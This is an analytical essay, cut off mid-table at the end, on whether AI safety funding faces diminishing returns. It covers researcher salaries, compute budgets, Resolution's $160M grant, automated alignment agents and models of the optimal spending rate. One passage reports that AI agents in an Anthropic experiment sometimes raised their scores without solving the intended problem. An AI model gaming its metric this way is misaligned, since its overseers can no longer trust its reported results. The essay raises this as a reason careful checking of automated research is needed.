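Funders can also use less of an evaluator's time per dollar granted. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Larger grants also reduce the time needed per dollar, and most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

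Part-time evaluators are another option. According to Manifund's bulletin, the Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve in its main round for 2026 and recommended $63 million across 115 grants. The head of the organisation that runs the process said it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where people can publish reviews of proposals and build a track record that might lead to a budget of their own. Its founders expect AI agents to do a substantial part of the work within a year or two. That may take longer than the founders expect, because the talent reviewer had heard that AI systems screen fellowship applicants poorly.

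Manifund's reported results from the platform's first round suggest that money was in short supply as well as evaluators. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects. An endorsement doesn't prove that a project was worth its full cost, but for grants of around $30,000, the round seems to have run out of money before it ran out of endorsed projects.

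## Whether rising costs absorb the extra money

When several funders want to hire from the same small group of people, employers may have to raise pay. Some of the extra money then goes to paying more for research the field would have had anyway. Spending per researcher can also rise because the research itself changes. A project that once needed only a researcher's time may now need thousands of dollars' worth of computing power a month, and the researcher may get much more done with it. Paying more for the same work lowers the marginal return on funding, while a productive new use for money makes that return fall more slowly as funding grows.

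### A budget that doubles

Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year on 50 researchers, at a full cost of $200,000 each. If its budget doubles to $20 million but the cost per researcher rises by 40% to $280,000, it can afford about 71 researchers, an increase of about 43%.

If the whole increase is higher pay for the same kind of work, about $5.7 million of the extra $10 million goes on higher prices and $4.3 million on more research. The organisation gains 21 researchers for the extra $10 million, or about $467,000 each. This is well above the $280,000 a new researcher costs, because the original 50 got a raise too. A donor who divides the new budget by the new number of staff will get $280,000 and underestimate how much the organisation spent to gain each extra researcher.

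Now suppose that pay stays the same and the extra $80,000 per researcher buys computing power. If that makes each researcher 40% more productive, total output doubles along with the budget, so returns haven't diminished. If it makes them only 10% more productive, output grows by 57%.

### What safety researchers earn

Job advertisements are the best public evidence on pay, although they show what employers offer rather than what they actually pay. Among nonprofits, the lowest salaries in the table below are for FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* and the Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer/Scientist*. The salaries for METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* are much higher. For AI companies, the table uses Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and an OpenAI job listed by the Effective Altruism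 Opportunities Board.

| Employer | Date of advertisement | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Undated, probably late 2025 | $120,000–190,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | July 2026 | $140,000–200,000 |
| Resolution, levels 3 and 4 | September 2026 | $236,000 and $346,000 |
| Resolution, levels 5 to 7 | September 2026 | $451,000, $670,000 and $930,000 |
| METR | About August 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
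| OpenAI | Undated | $250,000–445,000, plus equity |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000, plus equity |

Strong researchers who can run a well-defined project typically join Resolution at level 3 or 4. Someone at level 4 earns about twice as much as someone in the middle of the Center for AI Safety's range, so on pay alone they would have to do about twice as much good to give a donor the same return.

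Location explains part of the cost of staff. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists Resolution's level 3 pay as $236,000 in person and $141,000 remote, though Resolution considers remote staff only in exceptional cases. Resolution wants most of its researchers together in Berkeley because it expects its lines of work to help one another. In its launch post, Resolution argues that separate groups that share ideas every six months will get very few rounds of exchange if superintelligence arrives in a few years. So a donor with short timelines has more reason to fund the higher Berkeley salaries.

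METR's job advertisements give some idea of how fast pay is rising. In about 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000–365,000 and engineers $180,000–420,000. It later merged the two roles. In March 2026 it offered $250,000–450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and by June it offered $286,000–503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff*. The midpoint rose by about 13% between March and June, and since 2024 it has risen by about 51% for scientists and 32% for engineers. A 40% increase over roughly two years is therefore realistic for at least one employer.

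These ranges can also change because an employer wants more experienced people. What appears to be an earlier version of the Anthropic advertisement offered $315,000–340,000, which suggests a large increase by March 2026. But the top of the March 2026 range is lower than in *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, a 2024 advertisement with a nearly identical list of qualifications, which offered $280,000–600,000.

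### What happened to scientists' wages

Economists have studied a similar problem in government-funded science. Most research spending pays salaries, and a country can't quickly produce more physicists, so part of a bigger budget may just go to raising their pay. Goolsbee (1998) tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* using wage data from the US Current Population Survey. He found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' wages, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of how effective research funding is may be 30–50% too high.

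If an estimate is 30–50% too high, the true effect is 23–33% smaller than the estimate. Applying Goolsbee's correction crudely to a doubled budget would give 67–77% more research, compared with 43% in the example above.

Goolsbee also pointed out that employers without government money have to pay the higher wages too, so public spending can crowd out private research. Something similar could happen in AI safety if one organisation receives a very large grant. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety may have to match Resolution's offers or lose candidates, even though their own budgets haven't changed. This is an inference from the advertised salaries, and nobody has published a count of researchers who have moved for this reason.

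Later evidence challenges the crowding-out result. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied industries in many rich countries and firms in France. To separate cause from effect, they used predicted changes in defence research spending, which should depend less on how promising an industry's research already was. According to their abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, 10% more government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. The private increase reflected more research jobs as well as higher labour costs. Wages can rise while employment grows, so Goolsbee's wage result can still hold, but his warning about private research is less convincing.

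Goolsbee's premise still has some support. Lehr (2025), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, found that American firms can't hire as many inventors as they like at the going wage. But his estimates are for individual firms, which can hire inventors away from rivals. The economy as a whole has to find new ones, so his result doesn't directly show how much a nationwide spending increase would raise wages.

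A sudden increase in funding can also pay for weaker projects, even if wages stay the same. *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, by Clancy, describes a study of medical research funded by an unexpected budget increase after the 2008 financial crisis. Those projects had 7–43% worse publication results than normally funded ones, depending on the measure. From this and other studies, Clancy estimates that the marginal dollar of government research spending earns 36–93% of the average return on all research. He warns that there is no good evidence on very large budget changes. AI safety funders expect to roughly triple their giving in a single year, well outside the range he considers reliable.

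The American government can move physicists' wages because it is a major employer of them, directly or through contractors. Safety nonprofits, by contrast, recruit from a much larger market for machine learning researchers, where AI companies probably have far more influence on pay. If so, much of the recent rise in pay would have happened without extra donations. A dollar would still buy less research than before, but a donor who held back wouldn't bring pay down. Goolsbee's mechanism probably applies more strongly to people who can supervise other safety researchers, since few candidates have the experience.

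### Computing power in research budgets

MATS publishes separate figures for its fellows' stipends and computing budgets, so we can see how much each contributes to the cost increase across recent cohorts. MATS gave the summer 2026 amounts for the whole programme, and the table divides them by three to get monthly amounts. The other figures come from its advertisements for autumn and winter.

| Cohort | Stipend per month | Computing budget per month |
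|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | About $5,000 | About $4,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Winter 2027 | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 on technical tracks, up to $8,000 on others |

Combined pay and computing for a technical fellow could rise from about $9,000 to $22,400 a month between summer and winter. Computing accounts for about 90% of that increase. The winter figure is a maximum, so the average fellow may use much less, and the totals leave out housing, meals, travel, staff and mentors' time. Even so, attributing the whole increase in MATS's spending per fellow to higher pay would be a large error.

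Anthropic offers its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a full year, that would be roughly $200,000 in pay and $180,000 for computing. The fellows mostly use outside tools, such as public AI services and openly available models, so independent researchers could spend money in much the same way.

AI testing can also use more money as demand for tests grows. METR's main measure of AI capabilities, based on the length of tasks a model can complete, is close to its limit, and METR is building a replacement. It also plans to run many more evaluations, at the speed and reliability regulators would need. A larger testing budget could therefore give governments more information even if researchers' pay rises.

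Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets for computing and higher salaries. A single grant can therefore cover both, and the announced total doesn't separate them. Redwood Research, for example, is receiving more than $70 million over two years to expand its work, with no published breakdown.

Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, offers a rough check on whether rising costs absorb extra money. The grant is $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. That is more than 2.7 times Coefficient Giving's average yearly support over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. If capacity means the amount of work Epoch can do, most of the new money seems to be paying for more work rather than higher costs. However, Epoch may have other funders, and its budget was probably already above the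 four-year average.

FAR.AI's growth shows how hard it is to estimate cost per researcher from a funding total alone. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments made during 2025 by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. It didn't say how much of the money was for computing or how many years the money would last.

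Even at the top of FAR.AI's advertised range, 30 researchers would cost only $5.7 million a year in salaries. The $30 million also pays for fellowships and events, and possibly for several years of work, so it doesn't imply a cost of $1 million per researcher. FAR.AI had more than 40 staff by August 2026, according to a newer version of its *Research Scientist*. It was also hiring people to maintain its computing infrastructure and help researchers experiment on the largest openly available models.

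### The $160 million for Resolution

Resolution's $160M grant is about five times the size of FAR.AI's commitments for 2025, and automation is central to its plan. Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched the organisation, originally called Sequent, in June 2026. It announced the grant a month later. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the grant at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit.

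Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The base includes a small budget for regranting to outside alignment researchers and to shared infrastructure that the field relies on. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that its approach works.

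Resolution aims to develop mathematical and scientific reasons to be confident that an AI system will behave safely, including in situations its developers can't test. It plans to pay for AI systems to help with the reasoning and for specialised chips to run small and medium-sized experiments, but it rules out large training runs. It also pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the equity that AI companies offer.

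The conditional part of the grant lets Coefficient Giving commit a large sum without assuming that Resolution can use it all. If hiring goes badly and Resolution doesn't need the computing, Coefficient Giving should be able to keep some of the $52 million for other projects. Resolution hasn't published the exact conditions or the length of the grant, so the share for computing is unknown.

If Resolution had 60 staff for three years, each costing $500,000 a year including benefits and offices, staff would cost roughly $90 million. That would leave about $18 million of the base for computing, regrants and everything else. With the full conditional amount, the remainder would be about $70 million. A staff of 60 is realistic because Resolution first aimed for 40–80 within two years, and Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* later described a plan to exceed 60 within six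 months.

Such rapid hiring could raise costs elsewhere. At its launch, Resolution acknowledged that it might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could help found other organisations. It also had no plans to recruit people who still needed a lot of mentoring. The grant may therefore partly pay for work that Resolution's researchers would have done somewhere else, although they may do it faster at Resolution.

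### Research that funders can buy by the hour

*AI labour* means research or other work that AI systems do and that an organisation pays for as computing power. It could slow the fall in returns because an organisation can buy more of it without finding new employees, moving them to Berkeley or waiting years for them to become good researchers. To run ten times as many AI agents, an organisation mostly needs a computing budget ten times as large.

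In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that gave a cost for using AI agents to do alignment research. The agents had to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model as its teacher, a small-scale version of the problem people will face when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully trained strong model it closed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and closed 97%. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

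At Resolution's level 4 salary and eight hours a day, the two people's week of work would also have cost about $19,000. On those assumptions, the agents achieved far more for about the same money, not counting the time people spent setting up the experiment. If Resolution spent its entire conditional $52 million at $22 per hour, it would get about 2.4 million agent-hours. That equals a year of work by nearly 1,200 people, which is close to the low estimates of the whole field's workforce.

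An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's, depending on the problem. Anthropic's agents could check their progress against a numerical score, so they could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical when researchers can grade the outcome this way. It expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

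The ability to choose what to work on is harder to buy. According to Resolution, researchers learn which theorems to prove and which experiments to run through long experience and close mentoring. In June 2026, Resolution judged that AI systems were not yet as good at this as the best people, but that they were improving fast. It cited better coding agents since late 2025 and an AI disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. If AI systems also learn to choose good problems, funders will be able to buy more of the research process directly.

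Someone also has to check the results. Anthropic's agents sometimes raised their scores without solving the intended problem, including in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. The methods also failed to carry over to models in commercial use, according to Up to Speed's *Import AI 454*, a summary of a newsletter about AI research. Anthropic's later study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, covered more kinds of failure. In it, Claude trained models to do better on several public tests for problems such as deception and flattery. But Anthropic still describes measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging.

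Returns could fall suddenly once agents produce more results than people can check. Suppose a team can carefully review ten results a week. Paying for agents to produce ten results instead of five may double the team's useful output, but paying for a hundred may add almost nothing more unless the agents can also review results reliably or the team can easily pick out the best ten. Resolution hopes to use mathematical arguments and experiments as two separate filters for bad results, which would let each person work with more agents, but it is not confident that this will work in time.

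Some organisations may also be unable to buy the AI labour they want. Resolution predicts that AI companies will withhold their strongest models from the public for significant periods and refuse access to outside groups that lack good security. A large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects, but a small one may have to use weaker models, and its returns on computing would then fall sooner.

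The price will vary too. The $22 rate came from experiments on small models, with at most about four billion parameters, and each similar experiment on a much larger model would need more computing power. Safety organisations are probably too small a part of the market to push up the price of AI services, but they depend on prices that AI companies set. If an agent-hour cost twice as much next year for the same quality of work, a doubled computing budget would buy no extra research.

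## Mathematical models of how fast returns fall

Rising pay, a shortage of mentors and a shrinking list of projects all reduce how much progress each extra dollar buys. Mathematical models combine these effects in a single number, the returns exponent η (eta), and assume that progress per year is proportional to spending raised to the power η. If η is 1, doubling spending doubles progress. If η is below 1, returns diminish, and they fall faster the lower η is.

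The most detailed model of this kind for AI safety is in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). The paper calculates what share of their money funders should spend each year to give artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can do, the best chance of going well. In the model, the arrival of AGI stands in for the arrival of transformative AI.

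### The Cook–Corlouer model

The model has one funder, which controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety. It can spend this money on research or influence, and it invests the rest. Research spending adds to a stock that includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's degree of control over how others develop AI, which it can gain through, for example, personal connections or policy.

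The research stock grows according to this equation:

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λR

- R is the stock of research, and dR/dt is its growth per year.
- x is yearly spending on research, in millions of dollars.
- η is the returns exponent.
- α sets whether new research gets cheaper or dearer as the stock grows. It is positive if earlier work opens up problems that many people can tackle at once, and negative if newcomers need longer to catch up or progress depends on a few hard problems.
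- λ is the rate at which existing research gains value (if positive) or loses it (if negative).

Cook and Corlouer set α to 0 because they couldn't tell which effect was stronger. They set λ to −0.03, so 3% of the stock fades each year as AI changes and older findings stop applying.

Influence follows a similar equation, with an extra term for competition. They guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence over AI as in 2015, because more groups were competing for it, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much. Influence also fades much faster than research, losing half its value in about 2.8 years.

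The authors guessed that the returns exponent is 0.3 for research, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.6, and 0.2 for influence, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.5. An exponent of 0.3 means that the first fifth of the spending produces about 60% of the progress, which they found plausible. They suggested estimating the exponent from citations, votes on a research forum or ratings of researchers' output, but didn't do so.

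### What an exponent of 0.3 means

With η = 0.3, doubling yearly spending multiplies progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The marginal return is proportional to spending raised to the power η − 1, here −0.7. Doubling spending therefore cuts the marginal return to about 62% of its old level, and a tenfold increase cuts it to about 20%.

| Exponent | Progress from doubled spending | Marginal return after doubling | Marginal return at ten times the spending | Spending that fits if the bar halves |
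|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 54% | 13% | 2.2 times as much |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 62% | 20% | 2.7 times as much |
| 0.6 | 1.52 times | 76% | 40% | 5.7 times as much |

The last column converts the exponent into absorptive capacity. With an exponent of 0.3, a funder who halves the minimum value per dollar they will accept can spend 2.7 times as much before running out of projects that meet it.

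Funders expect to give about 3.3 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. If the curve relating funding to progress has an exponent of 0.3 and doesn't shift, that increase would buy about 43% more progress and cut the marginal return to 44% of its 2025 level. Across the authors' 90% interval for the exponent, the marginal return would fall to between 34% and 62% of its 2025 level. New researchers, better AI tools or new problems to work on would raise the curve, so the marginal return could fall less.

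The same arithmetic gives an idea of how far a funding bar should rise after a loss. When Open Philanthropy ranked its past grants after FTX's collapse, about 55% of the money would still have qualified under its new bar. Suppose a funder's budget falls to 55% of its old level while the available projects stay the same. The bar should then rise to 0.55^(η − 1) times its old level:

- 1.7 times at η = 0.1
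- 1.5 times at η = 0.3
- 1.3 times at η = 0.6

This is an illustration, not an estimate from data. Open Philanthropy's ranking can't show which exponent is right.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives a reason to expect a curve of this shape. It starts from a list with a few outstanding projects, more good ones and a huge number of mediocre ones. If the projects' value per dollar follows a power law, halving the minimum value per dollar that a funder will accept always multiplies the amount they can spend by the same factor. A funder who works down the list from the top therefore gets a curve with a constant exponent.

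In the comments on that post, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had published an earlier model of research funding, pointed out that the best remaining projects may all be about equally good because other funders have already taken the better ones. The curve would then start out flatter than a power law predicts. He also thought there could be a great many chances to fund mediocre research, especially if funders advertise that they will pay for it.

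### From research progress to a good outcome

The exponent describes progress in research or influence, but donors care about whether that progress leads to success. Cook and Corlouer combine the two stocks into a measure of "preparedness", which raises the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. In the lower part of the curve, each gain in preparedness adds more than the one before, while near the top further gains add little. They put the chance of success at 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022, which is in the lower part.

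They then ran the model with different amounts of starting money. The values below are roughly the percentage chance that AGI goes well, with success counting 2% less for each year it takes to arrive. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Starting money | Value | Gain per extra $1 billion since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 9.2 | |
| $2 billion | 21.9 | 7.9 |
| $4 billion | 31.7 | 4.9 |
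| $6 billion | 38.6 | 3.5 |
| $40 billion | 66.8 | 0.8 |

Raising the starting money from $4 billion to $6 billion increases the value by 22%, about what an exponent of 0.5 would give. So returns to total money fall more slowly than returns to yearly research spending, where the exponent is 0.3. The S-shaped curve probably explains part of the difference. The funder can also spread extra money over many years, which is worthwhile because returns fall steeply within a year.

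The central figure of $4 billion was soon out of date. When Cook and Corlouer published the model on 24 October 2022, they counted about $32 billion in total for effective altruism and assumed that roughly 15% of it would go to AI risk. The total included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed a few weeks later. Removing his fortune roughly halves the starting money, and in the model, halving a funder's money reduces the value by about 31%.

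### How much to spend each year

The main result in 2022 was that funders should spend roughly 5–35% of their capital a year for the rest of the decade, depending on when they expected AGI and how hard they thought it would be to make safe.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
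| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5–6.5% |

All nine figures depend on the authors' inputs, including their guesses for the exponents and their expectation that unspent money would grow by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. A higher exponent leads to faster spending, because the funder loses less by putting a lot of money into one year. The authors thought AI safety funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, which is below every figure in the table.

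Spending at the best rate was usually only 5–15% better than a simple policy of spending the investment returns and leaving the capital intact. When the authors allowed nearly all the inputs to vary at random, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year, though they ran few samples and called that result preliminary. This range is close to the roughly 4% implied by Open Philanthropy's policy in early 2023, so the model is weaker evidence for a large increase in spending than it would seem from the 35% figure.

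The authors also built a second model, in which the funder has a stock of capacity, such as skills, trust and people, and can use some of it on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. If the median date for AGI is 2030, the funder should use 5–10% of this capacity a year, compared with at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. Under every timeline, the heaviest use came after the most likely date for AGI. One reader wondered whether this strange result was a reason to reject the model. The authors' explanation was that waiting is better as long as capacity is growing faster than the chance of AGI arriving is falling.

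### Objections to the model

The economist Philip Trammell, who has built his own models of when to give, thought Cook and Corlouer were largely on the right track, but he found mistakes he considered large enough to make their numbers unreliable.

One mistake made the model's advice depend on whether money was counted in dollars or millions of dollars. The model allows for a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend some of its remaining money. Research has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Because the exponents differ, changing the units changes the relative size of the early and late spending terms. If a funder spends $100 million, the early term is about three times as large as the late one when x is in millions of dollars, but 100 times as large when x is in dollars.

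Cook replied that this mistake didn't affect the main results, because they assumed no spending after the alarm. He planned to use the same exponent for both periods in a later version and multiply the late returns by a constant. That would fix the problem, because a change of units would then affect both periods equally.

Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond. If the others would have paid for the urgent projects anyway, the donor may do better to save, but the others may be waiting for the same reason. The problem then becomes a game between donors, which quickly gets too complicated to solve. Cook thought a single funder was a good enough approximation because AI safety donors share a goal, and he doubted that their spending had much effect on what AI companies did. Trammell accepted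 that Cook might be right. In 2026, Coefficient Giving expects to provide just over half of the money from the largest funders, so the approximation is still reasonable, but it will get worse if many new donors arrive from Anthropic.

Another reader objected that some part of the model must be wrong, because lowering the funding bar far enough to spend so much would clearly be a terrible idea. The reader suggested that heavy spending might do harm, for instance by giving effective altruism a reputation for wasting money, or that worthwhile projects might be finite and funders might already be paying for all of them.

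The equation can't represent a funder running out of projects or extra spending doing harm. In it, another dollar always adds a little research, however much the funder spends, so the marginal return never reaches zero or turns negative. Good small projects went unfunded in 2023, which suggests that funders hadn't run out of projects. The possibility of harm is harder to dismiss, since John Wentworth made a similar argument about enormous government budgets. Even so, the reader who raised both points leaned towards spending more.

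Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that their model keeps the exponent fixed for decades, regardless of how fast spending has grown. This problem matters more now than it did in 2022. They thought returns were probably diminishing steeply at the time, because funders lacked evaluators and large projects, and that early grants could make later returns fall more slowly. They also suggested a version in which gradual growth in spending earns better returns than sudden growth, but left it out because it would have made the model harder to use and perhaps impossible to solve.

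In the model, a given budget produces the same progress whether a field reached it by tripling its spending in one year or by growing over ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the time organisations need to find mentors and train staff. An exponent that fits slow growth probably understates how far the marginal return falls when spending rises suddenly, as it did in 2026.

The authors considered the way they handled research by outsiders to be the biggest weakness of their work, especially for people with long timelines. If universities and companies would do most of the necessary research anyway, it matters little when philanthropists spend their money.

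### Dickens's model and its lower spending rates

Michael Dickens, who has written widely on when to give, built a simpler model and found much lower spending rates. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on AI safety research and invests the rest. The funder doesn't know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If the funder has paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder can put its remaining money to good use; otherwise, everyone dies.

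| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI hasn't arrived |
| About 2050 | Up to 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which amounts to a returns exponent of 1. He lists this assumption among the model's unrealistic simplifications. Returns diminish only in the chance of success, because each extra dollar is less likely to be the one that brings the total to the required amount.

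An exponent of 1 should favour faster spending than 0.3, so it can't explain why Dickens's rates are lower. They are probably lower largely because he values money left over after AGI. An earlier draft gave that money no value, and its best spending rates were much higher, reaching 100% of the budget under some conditions. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value. In a later comment, Cook guessed that capital most likely won't be useful after AGI and that donating more aggressively therefore makes sense. A funder who disagrees could reasonably spend more slowly, even with the same exponent and timelines.

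When a reader asked what would happen if people were scarcer than money, Dickens modelled labour as the resource and assumed that work on recruiting and training would increase it by 20% a year. With a median date of 2050, the best plan in this model was for everyone to work on recruiting and training until 2050, and only then on research. The result depends heavily on the 20% figure, and he wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

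### Newer models

Two economists have since published models that include safety spending, but both assume how quickly its returns diminish.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income would be worth spending. In his main case, he assumes that spending a full year's GDP removes half of the risk that money can remove, and that a second year's GDP removes half of what is left. He had no measurement of this effect, so he tried values from zero to 99%. In the main case, it was best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of them.

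Jones reports that at these levels of spending, 1% more money typically reduces the risk by about 0.2%. That figure isn't a returns exponent and is of little use for judging present budgets. The $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 is about 0.006% of American GDP, and on Jones's curve, doubling it would lower the marginal return by less than a hundredth of 1%. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, the same doubling would lower the marginal return by 38%. The difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, so Jones's large totals aren't evidence that the next billion dollars would do as much good as the last.

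The newest model, from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), describes how an AI company divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research, and safety research. In the starting case, half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example when the company studies models it has already released. The other half rises with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety research, so raising that share from 5% to 10% increases total safety learning by about a fifth.

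Those returns are similar to Cook and Corlouer's. Ten times the safety computing gives about 2.1 times the learning in Gan's model, while ten times the spending gives 2.0 times the progress in Cook and Corlouer's model with an exponent of 0.3. The similarity doesn't confirm Cook and Corlouer's guess, because Gan also assumed the exponent and describes the paper's results as the consequences of one scenario's judgements about risk. Gan's model is also about how a company divides its computing power, which can grow without being limited by the shortage of mentors that limits nonprofits.

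### The missing estimate

No one appears to have published an estimate of the returns exponent based on AI safety data. An old project abstract on the Future of Life Institute's website proposed something similar, a model of the marginal value of AI safety work under different timelines. The model would include diminishing returns and take its inputs from past predictions and expert judgement. The abstract gives no results.

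The nearest evidence comes from research in general. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined earlier estimates of how much new knowledge extra research resources produce. The average exponent was about 0.2, so doubling the resources would produce only about 15% more new knowledge. The title refers to researchers getting in one another's way, for example by duplicating work. The estimates varied a lot, and were higher in studies that measured resources by labour and lower in those that covered only rich countries. They also found some evidence of publication bias.

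Other evidence suggests a higher exponent. If the exponent η is constant, the marginal return equals η times the average return. Clancy estimates that the marginal dollar of government research spending returns 36–93% as much as the average research dollar, which corresponds to exponents of 0.36 to 0.93. This conversion is rough because his average covers all research, not only government-funded research.

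Open Philanthropy has used two different assumptions about how fast returns fall, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. For the charities GiveWell recommends, it assumed that 1% more spending lowers the marginal return by 0.375%. Economists often call the 0.375 η, which can cause confusion, because the returns exponent used here is 1 − 0.375, or 0.625. For grantmaking in general, Open Philanthropy's default is that halving the funding doubles the value of the next dollar, which is the limit as the exponent approaches zero. If a budget fell to 55% of its original size with the same projects available, the bar should rise to 1.25 times its earlier level under the first assumption and 1.8 times under the second.

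An Open Philanthropy staff member gave a reason to expect returns to fall more slowly across a whole cause than within any one part of it. As a funder lowers its bar, it can fund areas that weren't worth funding before instead of putting more money into the same ones. In AI safety, a funder who has paid for the best work on testing models could move on to security or policy. Adding new areas slows the fall less if they all need the same few senior people.

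Better data on AI safety might not settle how fast returns fall. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reviewed ways to estimate such exponents and found serious problems even in fields with good records. Researchers often can't tell which people or spending contributed to a given advance. In many cases, no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Estimates for AI safety are harder still because nobody can directly measure how much safer the world has become.

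Erdil and colleagues also warn that large spending affects prices. In the earlier example, where doubling the budget pays for only 43% more researchers, the exponent from money to researchers is about 0.5. If the exponent from researchers to progress is 0.6, the exponent from money to progress is their product, about 0.3. An estimate based on the number of researchers would then overstate the returns to donations.

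The best data for a first estimate are probably the curves that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators draw for each applicant. If the fund published them without names, other people could combine them and calculate an exponent for each round. The exponent would measure what the evaluators believed rather than what the grants achieved, but it would be based on real AI safety projects.

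## Whether returns fall faster for short or long timelines

A returns exponent describes how much progress extra money buys within a single year, but the number of years a donor has to give matters too. A donor who expects transformative AI in two years has to give all their money by then, while one who expects it in ten can spread the same amount out. The first donor may run out of good grants much sooner, even if returns fall at the same rate for both.

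### Two billion dollars over two years or ten

Suppose a donor has $2 billion for AI safety and is the field's only funder. No new researchers join, AI tools don't improve, and progress each year is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, the exponent Cook and Corlouer guessed for research. The donor spends $1 billion a year if transformative AI arrives in two years, or $200 million a year if it arrives in ten.

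The marginal return is proportional to yearly spending raised to the power −0.7. Yearly spending is five times higher in the two-year case, so the last dollar does about 3.1 times as much good when spending is spread over ten years instead of two (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1). If the donor's funding bar is the marginal return at $1 billion a year, they can spend that much each year, for a total of $10 billion over ten years or $2 billion over two.

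Yet doubling the budget cuts the marginal return to about 62% of its earlier level in both cases, so returns fall at the same proportional rate. The two-year donor just has a fifth as many years to find projects.

This comparison assumes that returns diminish with the amount spent each year. That assumption fits hiring and mentoring, because a field can only take on so many people at once. The comparison changes if returns instead diminish with total spending. That might happen because the first money pays for work on the easiest problems and later money goes to harder ones, however long the spending takes.

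| | Same total in both cases | Same yearly spending in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish with yearly spending | The next dollar does 3.1 times as much good over ten years | No difference |
| Returns diminish with total spending | No difference | The next dollar does 3.1 times as much good over two years |

People who disagree about timelines and funding often have different cells of this table in mind. Those who worry that short-timeline work will run out of good funding opportunities usually imagine a large sum that must be spent quickly, while those who think this work offers better returns usually imagine a field that does less work in total before transformative AI arrives.

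### Forethought's case for longer timelines

Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, published the research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* in January 2026. The note compares three dates by which AI systems might do all AI research and development, and pictures a quite different world for each.

| Date | Who probably leads | The wider world | Prospects for donors |
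|---|---|---|---|
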